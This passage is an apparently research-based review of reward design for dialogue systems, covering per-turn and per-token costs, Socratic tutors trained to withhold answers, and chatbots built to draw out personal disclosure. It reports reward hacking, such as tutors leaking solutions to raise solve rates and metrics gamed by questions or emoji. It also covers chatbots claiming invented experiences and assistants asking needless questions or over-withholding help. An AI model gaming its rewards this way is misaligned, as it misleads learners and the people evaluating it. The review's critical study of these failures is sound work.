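Designers can also penalise unproductive turns more heavily. Panagopoulos and colleagues trained simulated interviewers with a penalty for each step and a bonus of 10 for completing all categories of information. Some interviewers also received an index of stalling as an input and lost reward when the interview stalled. These interviewers gathered more information and completed more categories than the others. Because they had both an extra input and an extra penalty, the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

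### CollabLLM charges for text

Current assistants rarely ask anything when a request is vague, so a plain cost per turn would strengthen a habit they already have. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on a reward with three terms:

reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The tokens counted are those the user has to read and write. A language-model judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1. For each possible reply, another model plays the user and briefly continues the conversation three times, and the reply receives the average reward. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes code with several wrong assumptions, while the trained model asks the user about those points instead. Both replies score zero on immediate success, because the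 code is wrong and the question contains no program, but two turns later the question has a clear advantage.

Penalising each token also reduces the penalty for asking a question relative to that for giving a wrong answer. For coding and mathematics, the penalty per token (λ) was 0.0005. A 30-token question with a 20-token answer therefore incurs a penalty of 0.025, whereas a 600-token draft that misses the point incurs 0.30. If the penalty were per exchange, it would be the same for both.

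At this λ, the penalty reaches its cap at 2,000 tokens and does not increase with further text. The untrained model's mathematics conversations averaged 3,400 tokens in testing, which is already past that point. For documents, λ was 0.0001, so the penalty reaches its cap at 10,000 tokens.

Wu and colleagues tested their models with simulated users. The version trained by online preference learning solved 16.5 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 11.0 per cent for the untrained model and 12.5 per cent for the untrained model when prompted to ask questions. Its conversations were also the shortest of the three, at 2,370 tokens. Its interactivity score for document writing rose from 46 to 92 out of 100, but this is weaker evidence, because interactivity was part of the training reward and the judge's top grade requires the assistant to ask all relevant questions.

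The researchers then had 201 crowd workers each write a document with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model. People spent 10.4 per cent less time with it than with the untrained model, and 15.6 per cent less than with the prompted one, which often asked needless questions. One worker complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over", though another had to repeat information to the trained one. All participants had to complete at least eight turns, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have finished in fewer turns with the trained model.

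A test on questions about short texts measured needless asking more directly. The trained model asked for clarification on 52.8 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3 per cent before training, but it also failed to answer 27.7 per cent of the clear ones directly, up from 9.6 per cent. The researchers had trained this version on coding, so some loss of judgement elsewhere isn't surprising. The habit of asking barely transferred to everyday requests. When Zhang and colleagues tested CollabLLM on their vaguest requests, it asked a question for 4.4 per cent of them, while the same Llama model trained with their method did so for 82.0 per cent.

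### Charging for the user's effort

Two questions of equal length may demand very different amounts of work. "Which city?" takes a second to answer, but "Which function raises the error?" may send the user into the code for an hour. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, therefore charged for each question according to the effort of answering it:

| Kind of question | Effect on reward |
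|---|---|
| The user already knows the answer | +0.05 once, if all questions are of this kind |
| The user thinks about it but can't answer | −0.1 each |
| The user would have to look something up or investigate | −0.5 each |

Success is worth at most 1 point, and a question that requires investigation incurs a 0.5-point penalty, so asking one increases the expected reward only if it raises the expected success score by more than 0.5. Questions the user can easily answer carry no penalty, however many the assistant asks. A separate reward for following the user's stated preferences discourages questions somewhat, since those preferences might include not being asked anything.

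Sun and colleagues tested the reward on a task in which the assistant starts from a vague request and has to find the functions that need changing in a piece of software. A model trained on all the rewards scored 56.3 out of 100 for finding the right functions, practically the same as the 56.8 scored by a model trained on success alone. With all the rewards, 75.6 per cent of sessions demanded little of the simulated user, compared with 42.5 per cent with success alone. In this task, sparing the user effort seems to have barely reduced success. The scoring also counts a wrong answer to a vague request as high effort if the assistant asked nothing, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake. This prevents a model from improving its effort score simply by never asking questions. In a follow-up study, real users were also more satisfied with the trained model on coding tasks.

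A much smaller penalty can work too. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) subtracted 0.01 times a measure of effort that combines turns, the user's tokens and the assistant's tokens. Each part is at most 1, and so is their weighted sum, so the penalty never exceeds the reward for one percentage point of task success. This makes it close to a tie-breaker. The training method compares several conversations about the same task and rescales the differences in reward between them, so effort decides which behaviour is strengthened when all of them succeed equally, but hardly matters when they differ in success.

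The assistant also drafts an answer privately, predicts how the user would react, and revises the draft if it expects a complaint. Training it to make these predictions reduced the number of user replies by 8 per cent in coding and 17 per cent in writing, and raised the task scores. On mathematics, the full method reached 79.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.1 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. The hidden drafts don't count as effort, which is fair to the extent that the user doesn't have to read them, but the user still has to wait while the assistant writes them.

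Zeng and colleagues also encouraged the assistant to ask more questions, and its task score fell in mathematics, coding and writing. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) similarly attributes its agent's improvement to the content of the questions, since the agent did not ask more or longer ones. Both studies used simulated users, who never become irritated, so the results probably understate the harm of asking too many questions.

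### One message compared with a conversation

The strongest evidence that some tasks need many turns comes from a study of school start times. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) built agents that help people without mathematical training use optimisation software. The task was to assign each of ten San Francisco schools one of three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. Language models played 436 parents, principals and officials, each with a hidden formula for scoring schedules. The formula combined the start time at one school, the number of students starting at once, and the average change from current times. The simulated people could check how well a proposed schedule suited them, but had to explain their wishes in ordinary language. A conversation succeeded if it reached a schedule with the highest possible score.

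The researchers tested their best agent with a single message and in a full conversation. This agent changed the optimisation model only through four fixed tools. The researchers also compared it in conversation with an agent that wrote its own code and a general chatbot that had no information about the problem. The last two columns of the table show these results scored with the reward from the restaurant example, using a bonus of 20 and a penalty of 1 or 2 per exchange.

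| Agent and setting | Exchanges | Success | Reward at cost 1 | Reward at cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, one message | 1 | 16.7% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Best agent, one message, user told to share everything | 1 | 26.3% | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Best agent, conversation | 6.52 | 65.1% | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Code-writing agent, conversation | 6.10 | 54.8% | 4.9 | −1.2 |
| General chatbot, conversation | 8.84 | 31.4% | −2.6 | −11.4 |

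The schools and parents are the same in both columns. The conversation is clearly worth having when the penalty is 1, but when it is 2, a developer would replace the conversation with a single message and accept a success rate of 26.3 per cent at best.

Telling users to put everything in the first message helped much less than conversation did. Even users who spoke in exact figures succeeded only 33.5 per cent of the time with one complete message, compared with 73.4 per cent in conversation. Drossman and colleagues explain this by preference discovery. For example, a person may ask for a later start and realise only on seeing the schedule that too many students now arrive at once. No initial question would have revealed that objection, because the person didn't have it yet.

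Turn count is also a poor guide to which agent is better. The general chatbot had the longest conversations and the lowest success rate, since users had to explain the whole problem to it. But the code-writing agent had slightly shorter conversations than the best agent and succeeded less often. Drossman and colleagues suspect some of its conversations were short because they stopped too early. About 44 per cent of its conversations ended with the user satisfied with a lesser schedule or seeing no way forward, compared with 35 per cent for the best agent. In one conversation, the code-writing agent left a school without a required start time, and the principal it was advising had no way to recognise the mistake.

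Unlike most real parents, the simulated users could reliably tell whether a schedule was the best possible for them. They would also continue for up to 20 turns, which real parents might not do. The advantage may therefore not be the same size with real parents, although a live study discussed later also found that better agents took more turns.

### When fewer turns is a sound target

A per-turn penalty is most defensible when users know what they want, can say it in a sentence or two, and can easily tell whether they got it. In a password reset, for example, most extra turns will be repairs or repeated questions, and the user will notice a wrong result immediately. The penalty is much riskier when users form their preferences by reacting to proposals or can't detect a bad answer, because the assistant can then save turns by skipping work that nobody will miss until later.

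Even when turn count falls as an assistant improves, it may be a poor optimisation target. When Drossman and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with the more capable GPT-4.1 in their best agent, conversations shortened from 12.6 to 6.5 exchanges and success rose from 34.4 to 65.1 per cent. Penalising GPT-3.5 for length would also have shortened its conversations, but probably by making it accept worse schedules.

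To tell these cases apart, a developer can give the same tasks to versions trained with different penalties and compare both success and conversation length, including on the hardest tasks. Comparing only the successful conversations would be misleading, because an assistant that abandons every difficult request succeeds only on easy ones, so its successful conversations are short.

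## Tutors rewarded for asking and withholding

A tutor that answers at once uses fewer turns, but may leave the student no better at the next problem. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. Some used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others used GPT Tutor, which had prompts meant to protect learning. Practice grades were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17 per cent lower than students who had never had access. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss, a much smaller benefit than its practice grades suggested.

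Results like these give developers a reason to build Socratic tutors, which teach by asking questions. Such a tutor should ask more, reveal less of the answer and keep the exchange going, so question ratio, disclosure level and turn count can all become targets together.

### How HeuristicEdu scores a reply

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, built HeuristicEdu, a Socratic science tutor for Chinese primary-school children. They started from 10,512 questions that children aged 8 to 12 had typed into the Dr. Curious platform. After removing 1,601 that were not about science, they grouped the rest by topic and picked 134 popular questions that had led to follow-ups. They reconstructed 395 conversations from the logs, using the children's own follow-ups where these existed. They generated another 402, so just over half of the 797 training conversations are synthetic.

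The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate these conversations. They then used reinforcement learning, comparing each reply's reward with the average for eight replies to the same prompt. The reward is

reward = α × cognitive depth + β × engagement − γ × directness

The cognitive depth term uses Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of mental work from remembering to creating. A language-model judge places the child's last message and the tutor's reply on the scale, and the term is the difference between the two levels divided by 5. Software scores engagement from 0 to 1 by looking for features, such as rhetorical questions, analogies and invitations to guess, that were associated with follow-up questions in the platform's logs.

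Directness is a measure of answer disclosure. For each question, the researchers listed scientific terms that the child should discover, such as "photosynthesis" for a question about plants. Then

directness = listed terms that the tutor introduces ÷ all listed terms

A term doesn't count if the child has just used it. Without this exception, a tutor could not discuss chlorophyll with a child who had asked about it.

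Suppose a child asks a question at level 2. The tutor's reply is at level 4, scores 0.8 for engagement and introduces one of four listed terms. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the reward is 0.16 + 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.43. Leaving out the term would add 0.05. An extra rhetorical question that raised engagement to 1 would add 0.08.

The bot controls all three terms, as it does the question reward of Jaques and colleagues, and none of them depends on how the child responds. A question far too hard for an eight-year-old can therefore receive a higher reward than a question the child could answer.

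### What the keyword check misses

The researchers tested the tutor on 30 questions they had kept out of training. The language model Qwen-plus played the child for up to four rounds. The leakage rate is the share of conversations in which the tutor used a listed term. The main measure of success was

Scaffolding Effectiveness = conversations in which the child states the target concept and the tutor uses no listed term ÷ all conversations

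A keyword check misses paraphrases, so a tutor can give away photosynthesis without naming it by saying that leaves use light to turn air and water into sugar. The check can also penalise good teaching. The formula for Scaffolding Effectiveness has no exception for terms the child has used, so a tutor that says "Yes, photosynthesis!" after the child has worked it out would fail.

Conversation Depth, the other new metric, is the share of the child's replies that differ enough in meaning from the tutor's preceding message. Software converts each message into a list of numbers, and a reply counts if the similarity between the two lists is below 0.70. Despite its name, the metric does not count turns. A child who suddenly changes the subject would raise it.

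Another problem is that the model simulating the child could probably give the answer from the start. Wang and colleagues compared its messages with the nearest real follow-ups and found an average similarity of 0.449, which they took as a sign that it stayed on topic without copying. But this comparison doesn't test whether the model lacks the knowledge a child would lack. Scaffolding Effectiveness may therefore measure how well a tutor gets a model to produce an answer it could already give.

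### Why the best version had no directness penalty

The last column of the table shows how often the tutor withheld the terms and the child still failed to state the concept. It can be calculated from the other two columns because a conversation with a leak can't count as effective.

| Version | Effective | Leaked | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B, no Socratic training | 0.0% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
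| 7B model, Socratic prompt only | 30.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| 7B model after imitation | 50.0% | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| Imitation, then full reward | 43.3% | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Imitation, then reward without directness | 63.3% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-plus, Socratic prompt and restrictions on terms | 40.0% | 6.7% | 53.3% |

The rise from 30.0 to 63.3 per cent, or from 9 to 19 conversations, is unlikely to be due to chance. Restricting the terms through a prompt gave the lowest leakage, so a developer who looked only at leakage would have chosen that version, but in more than half of its conversations the child never reached the concept.

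Oddly, the directness penalty made leakage worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged scientific vocabulary in general, including words the tutor needed for good hints, and conflicted with the engagement term, which favours rich language. This could explain why fewer children reached the concept, but not why a tutor penalised for using listed terms used them more often.

Chance could also plausibly explain the difference. The full reward produced 13 effective conversations and 7 leaks, compared with 19 and 4 without the penalty, and differences of this size are not statistically significant with 30 questions each. The researchers also tried nine other combinations of weights. The best of them, which included a small directness penalty, was effective in only 40.0 per cent of conversations, fewer than after imitation alone. They report that every combination with γ of at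 least 0.20 and β of at most 0.40 had a negative overall score (effectiveness minus half the leakage rate). Yet the full reward in the table, with γ = 0.2 and β = 0.4, scored 0.317. Results seem to vary a lot between training runs.

The evidence better supports the conclusion that the penalty was unnecessary here. When asked why the sky is blue, the trained tutor asks what colour it is at sunset and why the colour might change. The other two reward terms already favour a reply like this, and it contains none of the listed terms.

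### Good scores without teaching

In an invented conversation, a child asks a tutor why plants need sunlight. The tutor says that leaves are the tiniest kitchens in the world, making sugar from air, water and light, and asks what the child would cook there. The child says pizza. The tutor asks what would happen to the kitchen if the sun went out, and the child says it would get cold. The tutor asks what the child would invent to save the plant, and the child suggests a giant lamp. The tutor praises the idea and asks what leaves make with light, and the child says sugar.

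The tutor gave the explanation away in its first message and never helped the child understand it, and the child has only repeated one word. Yet the tutor asked a question in every message, used no listed term and filled all four rounds. Conversation Depth would probably be high too, because the replies wander, and a lenient judge might accept the last answer as the target concept.

A transcript in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* has a similar fault. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key instead of the square key and gets 9, and the student must find the correct answer. The number entered was 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor has the student calculate 9² and then says the answer is 81. It adds that it is not giving the answer away and asks the student for it. The student says 81, and the tutor praises them for working it out alone.

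Three of the tutor's four messages contain a question. The researchers present this conversation as a good example of guidance. In their bad example, another model solves the same problem fully and correctly.

### Rewarding what the student can do afterwards

The reward in that study should have caught the mistake, because it includes whether the student can solve the problem after the conversation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the tutor, with Llama-3.1-8B as the student, on 10,000 mathematics problems that the student rarely or only sometimes solved alone. After each conversation, the student attempts the problem eight times. The reward is

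reward = solve rate − λ if any judge rejects the conversation

The solve rate is the share of the eight attempts that are correct. The judges are language models that check the whole conversation for leaked answers or for long, unnatural or domineering messages. Unlike a keyword list, they can recognise a paraphrase. They are also instructed to reject a tutor that works through the key steps without involving the student.

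Leaking the answer increases the tutor's reward only if it raises the solve rate by more than λ. With λ at 0.75, the tutor receives 0.25 if the student gets all eight attempts right after a leak, but 0.375 if the student gets three right after an acceptable conversation. If λ is at least 1, no rejected conversation can score higher than an accepted one. The researchers trained a tutor at each of several values of λ and tested them all on 500 new problems.

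| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| No reward for solve rate | 7.6 | 3.4% |

The trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, of gain against leakage consists of the tutors that no other tutor beats on both measures. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cuts leakage by 64 percentage points and lowers gain by only 5, so most of the leaks did little for the student. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts leakage by another 20 points but lowers gain by almost 10. The tutor trained at 1.0 does worse on both measures than the one trained at 1.25, and with results this uneven, the table is not a reliable guide to the exact best value of λ.

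When the judges' approval is the only target (last row), the tutor almost never leaks the solution, but it helps the student less than it did before training.

The solve rate does not measure learning either. The student attempts the same problem with the conversation still in view, so it can copy a leaked answer, and the tutor with the highest gain leaked answers in nine out of ten conversations. The researchers acknowledge that measuring learning would require a later test on new problems, and that they did not validate the tutor with real students. The solve rate resembles the practice grades in the trial by Bastani and colleagues, which were highest relative to later performance when students had help at hand.

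*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) reports the same exploit in medical teaching. When the reward emphasised whether a group of students reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it early. The researchers then scored Socratic teaching separately and let a safety check veto the reward.

Better models weaken the trade-off. In *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested several with a similar simulated student and a prompt based on a standard method of mathematical problem-solving. GPT-5.2 raised the solve rate by 34 percentage points without any detected leak. Gemini 3 Pro raised it by only 8 points, despite leaking in 40 per cent of its responses.

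Improving all three measures doesn't guarantee a better outcome either, even with simulated students. *SocraticRepair* (Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang, 2026) trained a tutor to help students find bugs in their programs. Compared with GPT-4o, it had longer conversations (8.04 rounds against 4.99), revealed the solution too early in fewer of them (12.6 per cent against 33.3) and asked better questions, according to a language-model judge. But it completed 93.1 per cent of conversations successfully, against 95.6 per cent for GPT-4o. Faults in the simulated student caused most of both tutors' failures, so the two are best regarded as equal on this measure. The judge rated the trained tutor slightly lower for technical correctness and for responding to what the student had just said.

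### A limit on help for each turn

Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a tutor deployed in two university programming courses. The tutor caps answer disclosure rather than minimising it, using eight levels of help. Level 0 is encouragement, level 3 is a leading question about the next step, level 4 is a description of the approach in words, and level 7 is the full solution. Before each reply, ordinary program code sets the highest level allowed.

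This code uses the system's record of what the student has mastered and never reads the student's messages, so students can't raise the limit by pleading. Weaker students may receive more help. A student stuck on faulty code can always get at least level 4, while a student taking an exam gets almost no help. Pattern-matching software then removes solution code from the reply, and a language-model judge checks risky drafts and can send them back for revision.

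Pisan also counts excessive withholding as a failure, arguing that frustrated students will go back to an unguarded chatbot. To pass, the tutor had to stay within the limit on at least 95 per cent of turns under pressure. The judge could also send back no more than 5 per cent of its replies to honest requests, so a tutor that refused everything would fail.

In the first run, the judge rejected 43 per cent of replies to honest requests, and only 54 per cent of turns under pressure appeared to stay within the limit. The scoring model had not seen the course materials that the tutor cited, so it had marked legitimate citations as violations, and the real figure for turns under pressure was about 77 per cent. Recording a reason for each rejection helped to find faults like this one. After several rounds of repairs, the rejection rate for honest requests was 0 per cent, and the share of turns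 under pressure within the limit was 100 per cent.

In one late failure, the tutor wrote no code but told the student to replace "less than or equal" with "less than", which was the complete solution to the bug. A code detector can't catch a solution given in plain words. The final scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each run had only about two dozen turns, with scripted students. Pisan does not claim that the tutor improves learning.

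### Whether any count predicted learning

The largest relevant study of real students gives little support to any of the counts. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave each of 2,383 people an hour of AI tutoring, an hour of human tutoring, or no tutoring. Before and after, participants worked unaided on tests modelled on the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than no tutoring did, and its results were statistically equivalent to those of human tutoring.

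Across the twelve AI tutors tested on both parts of the exam, the number of messages students sent had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with average learning gain (1 would be a perfect match). Students using GPT-5.5 Pro sent the fewest messages, 13.5 per session, and had the second-highest gain. However, the study detected no reliable differences in gain among these tutors, so no feature of the tutors could have predicted gain well.

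Comparing individual sessions gives turn count slightly more support. In the mathematics part, ten more student messages were associated with 0.52 more practice problems solved at the first attempt, and ten more such problems were associated with 5.62 points more gain. If the two figures are multiplied, ten extra messages would correspond to about 0.3 points more gain. These associations were not significant in the verbal part. The researchers also chose this measure of practice after comparing several, and students may have solved more problems because they were learning quickly.

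Northcutt and colleagues checked whether at least four of the tutor's messages in each session contained a question mark or an invitation to respond. Every AI session passed, so the check could not distinguish between AI tutors. They combined it with five other signs of good teaching, such as asking for explanations and asking the student to attempt a problem early. Across the twelve tutors, the correlation between rank on the average of these six signs and rank on learning gain was almost exactly zero. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the signs and tenth on gain. Human tutors scored lower on the signs than any AI tutor, though they were speaking and the AI tutors were typing.

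One of the six signs of good teaching is a long tutor message that gives a solution or calculation after the student has replied. The researchers include it because students can learn from worked examples. A measure of answer disclosure could count the same message as giving away the answer, so the timing of an explanation may matter more than how much it reveals.

The study also compared detailed and minimal prompts in a small pilot. The detailed prompts told the tutor, among other things, to ask for explanations and to have the student attempt a problem before giving hints. Sessions with these prompts had an average gain of 8.85 points, compared with 14.27 for minimal prompts. The pilot doesn't settle whether such instructions help, because the differences were not significant after adjustment and two later models did better with the detailed prompts.

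Other trials show that tutors built to withhold answers can work, but not that withholding is the reason. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) tested the teaching model LearnLM with 165 pupils at British secondary schools. Pupils tutored by LearnLM solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for those with human tutors alone. The human tutors praised its Socratic questions. Yet in the test described above, a version of LearnLM raised the simulated student's solve rate by only 4.3 percentage points. The versions and tasks differ, but this gives reason to doubt that gains with simulated students show which tutors work best for real pupils.

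*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 19 classes with Socratic coaches and 25 with assistants that explained things on demand, so its overall result can't be attributed to withholding. *EduGuard* (2026) compares a guarded programming tutor with an ordinary one more directly. Scores rose from 68.4 to 81.2 per cent with the guarded tutor and from 67.9 to 74.2 per cent with the ordinary one, but only ten students took part.

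The trial by Bastani and colleagues remains the best evidence for guarded tutors, although it compares two complete designs rather than different amounts of disclosure. Pisan plans a more specific trial, in which students will have no tutor, the guarded tutor, or a version allowed to explain everything. Two weeks later, they will take a test without help.

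## Chatbots designed to draw out personal disclosure

In an interview or a counselling session, unlike in tutoring, the user has the information, and developers have built several chatbots to draw it out. The developers often treat what the user reveals as evidence that the user trusts the chatbot.

### Disclosure as a sign of trust

According to social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973, a relationship deepens as two people tell each other about more topics and more private ones. People who hear something personal also often reveal something in return. Chatbot researchers apply the theory in reverse and infer that a user who reveals a lot probably feels close to the chatbot. Counsellors also welcome disclosure because they can't work on a problem that the client keeps hidden.

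Even if trust leads people to disclose, disclosure alone is poor evidence of trust. People may also disclose because somebody asks them bluntly, or because they are too upset to hold back.

In *Can LLMs and humans be friends?*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) had young South Koreans chat with GPT-4o about increasingly personal topics. Participants felt closer to their partner as the topics deepened, both in a first study of 29 people, who thought they were talking to a human, and in a second study of 53 people. Whether the chatbot's character resembled their own mattered less. The researchers varied the chatbot's character but not how fast the topics deepened, so some of the closeness may have come from talking for longer.

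A larger trial makes this explanation more plausible. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) randomly assigned 992 people to chatbots that gave relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had a summary of the user's earlier sessions or questionnaire answers, while others had no personal information. Repeated sessions affected closeness more than personalisation did. If a chatbot's disclosure score rises over a week, users may just be getting used to it.

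### How researchers score depth

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* used a language model to rate disclosure. In its rubric, being 25 and working in a bakery is level 2 for information, while years of insomnia and several medications are level 3. For thoughts, wanting to go to medical school is level 2, and hating oneself for lashing out at a friend is level 3. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with writing about gratitude, GPT-5.2 rated the feelings in each text as absent, mild or deep. It scored every text five times, which evens out random variation but can't correct a consistent error, such as mistaking flowery writing for deep feeling.

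Surface markers are easier to detect, but also easier to exploit. *Dialoging Resonance* annotates exclamation marks, interjections and emoji as signs of emotional disclosure. "Wow!" could therefore be rated the same as an admission of grief, and a chatbot rewarded for emotional disclosure could earn its reward by getting users to send emoji.

Some high figures for agreement between annotators need qualification. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a study of people working with a robot, human annotators reached a kappa of 0.900 on three levels of disclosure, but only after discussing their disagreements. When the researchers added ChatGPT-5 as a third rater, agreement fell to 0.726 on disclosure but was higher, at 0.817, on utterance type. *The Rise of AI Companions*, which also uses three levels, reports a corresponding figure of 0.89 for disclosure.

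Researchers can also ask users how much they disclosed. Participants in the robot study answered five such questions. Such answers help to check a transcript score, although users may not remember or recognise everything they revealed.

### An interviewer that learns from its failures

*RaPSIL* (Hama, Otsuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese-language interviewer chatbot meant to learn about a person's interests, dislikes, work, personality and life goals without making them uncomfortable. The researchers began with chats between three human interviewers and 52 respondents, in which the interviewers noted the purpose of each message they sent. GPT-4o scored the dialogues on naturalness, how well they suited the other person, and strategy, which includes obtaining missing information, each out of 10. The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on only the dialogues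 that scored above 24 out of 30, roughly the top fifth.

This model then interviewed simulated respondents. GPT-4o analysed what went wrong in low-scoring dialogues and wrote improved messages, which the researchers stored in a database. For each new message, the system retrieved the two stored examples that best matched the current conversation and added them to its prompt. High-scoring dialogues became further training data. The researchers repeated the process five times.

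The target therefore combined disclosure with tact. At least a day before the test, 30 people wrote descriptions of themselves. Each then exchanged 50 messages with RaPSIL and with each of three other systems. A language model extracted statements from each conversation and compared them with the person's description. Recall is the share of the description that came up in the conversation, and precision is the share of the extracted statements that matched the description. The table compares RaPSIL with the same base model given only a prompt.

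| | Prompt only | RaPSIL |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 26.5% | 29.3% |
| Precision | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Statements about dislikes | 3.10 | 1.57 |
| Statements about personality | 4.73 | 3.17 |
| Statements about life goals | 3.20 | 4.07 |
| Small talk and other statements | 1.83 | 3.13 |

Users rated RaPSIL 3.87 out of 5 for fun and 3.50 for wanting to talk again, significantly higher than the other three systems. But the system did not draw out more of what Hama and colleagues consider sensitive. Statements about dislikes, personality and goals together fell from 11.0 to 8.8 per person. The improvement in recall is also small compared with the standard deviations across people, which were 13 to 17 points.

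The accuracy measure also has a flaw. If somebody mentions a fear that they left out of their description, precision falls, even though an interviewer might hope for exactly this kind of disclosure. Hama and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses such insights. They did not test the parts of the system separately, so it isn't clear how much the stored failures helped. They also did not test whether people got anything useful from the interview, such as better career advice.

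### YIELD and the length of answers

De Lima and Yang (2026), in *YIELD*, studied agents that collect information for an institution rather than for the user. They assembled 2,281 human dialogues, averaging 171 turns, from academic interviews, journalism, court proceedings and oral history. They then trained models to ask the next question, either by imitation alone or with a reward:

reward = number of entities in the answer that neither speaker has mentioned before

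Entities are things like people, places and dates that software recognises in the text. A question's score also includes later answers, with a discount factor of 0.9 for each further step. Training gives more weight to human questions that led to more new entities than expected. Entities that the interviewer introduces don't count, so it can't raise its score by having them repeated back.

This reward measures how much information people disclose and largely ignores emotional depth. An interviewer can earn up to ten points when a veteran lists ten towns, but may earn none when a veteran admits to being ashamed of surviving. In the oral histories, single answers earned as many as 223 points because respondents told very long stories.

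De Lima and Yang evaluated the models partly by whether respondents talk more than the interviewer:

turn-length ratio = average length of the respondent's turns ÷ average length of the interviewer's turns

The baseline is the original dialogues with their turns shuffled, so answers can appear as questions and questions as answers. The table gives the ratios for the original dialogues, the baseline, and three versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

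| | Academic | Journalism | Court | Oral history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human interviewers | 1.67 | 3.05 | 1.23 | 3.19 |
| Shuffled turns | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Prompted model | 1.16 | 2.07 | 1.09 | 2.22 |
| Trained by imitation | 1.88 | 3.50 | 1.35 | 3.67 |
| Trained with the reward | 1.86 | 3.23 | 1.27 | 3.60 |

The shuffled ratios are close to 1, so the ratio detects the difference between the two roles. But like the question ratio, it ignores the order of an interviewer's questions, so it can't detect whether the questions fit the answers.

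The models' scores are even weaker evidence. Each model was given five turns from a human dialogue and wrote only the next question, which nobody answered. All the respondent's words came from the original transcript, so a model could change the ratio only through the length of its own question. The trained models scored higher because their questions were shorter, averaging about 11 tokens in academic interviews, compared with 40 for the prompted model and 17 for humans. It is unknown whether the trained models would draw longer answers from people.

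A second metric, progression, measures how far each turn moves in meaning from the previous ones. The shuffled dialogues scored higher on it than the real ones in all four fields. Maximising progression would reward incoherence, so it makes sense as a target only when the aim is to match the score of real dialogues.

Crowd workers preferred the prompted model. Three workers rated each of 100 dialogue excerpts, and on a 5-point scale for effective probing the prompted model scored 4.17, human interviewers 3.71, the imitation model 3.57 and the reward-trained model 3.45. The prompted model also scored highest on the other four scales. De Lima and Yang suggest that the workers favoured fuller questions, and note that the trained models' ratings were closer to the human interviewers'. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to imitate interviewers, but it doesn't show that the trained models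 ask better questions. The study had no live respondents, so it could not measure whether anyone was better off.

### A chatbot with an invented past

*Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative* (Hardy, Paranjape and Manning, 2021) reports experiments with a social chatbot on Amazon's Alexa devices. Users' replies were 23 per cent longer on average when the chatbot made statements instead of asking questions. Personal statements were especially effective with passive users. Some of these statements described experiences the chatbot couldn't have had, such as eating too much ice cream the day before.

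*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* tests a chatbot with an invented biography. The chatbot first asks users about a concern at work. GPT-4o then writes five fictional characters who have overcome something similar, and the user picks one to talk to. A computer science student worried about finding a job might get a young graduate who also struggled to break into AI research. The researchers designed the prompts to increase rapport, but did not train the model on any score. They randomly assigned people to this chatbot, one with no character, or one that could make brief remarks such as "I've felt that too", and analysed 170 conversations.

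| | No character | Brief remarks | Invented past |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Relevant to me" (1 to 7) | 4.19 | 4.24 | 5.75 |
| Bond with the chatbot (1 to 7) | 2.89 | 3.25 | 4.26 |
| Engagement (1 to 7) | 4.57 | 4.92 | 5.56 |
| User's mean disclosure in the opening questions (0 to 3) | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| User's mean disclosure in the main conversation (0 to 3) | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.78 |

The invented past increased rapport but not disclosure. The researchers emphasise that users disclosed something deep 62.0 per cent of the time directly after the chatbot had done so, and 24.9 per cent of the time after its other messages. But the chatbot's average disclosure level was 0.44, and a message had to reach level 2 to count as deep, so at most 22 per cent of its messages can have been deep. Users would then have disclosed something deep in at most about a third of their replies, compared with 37.7 per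 cent of replies to the chatbot with no character.

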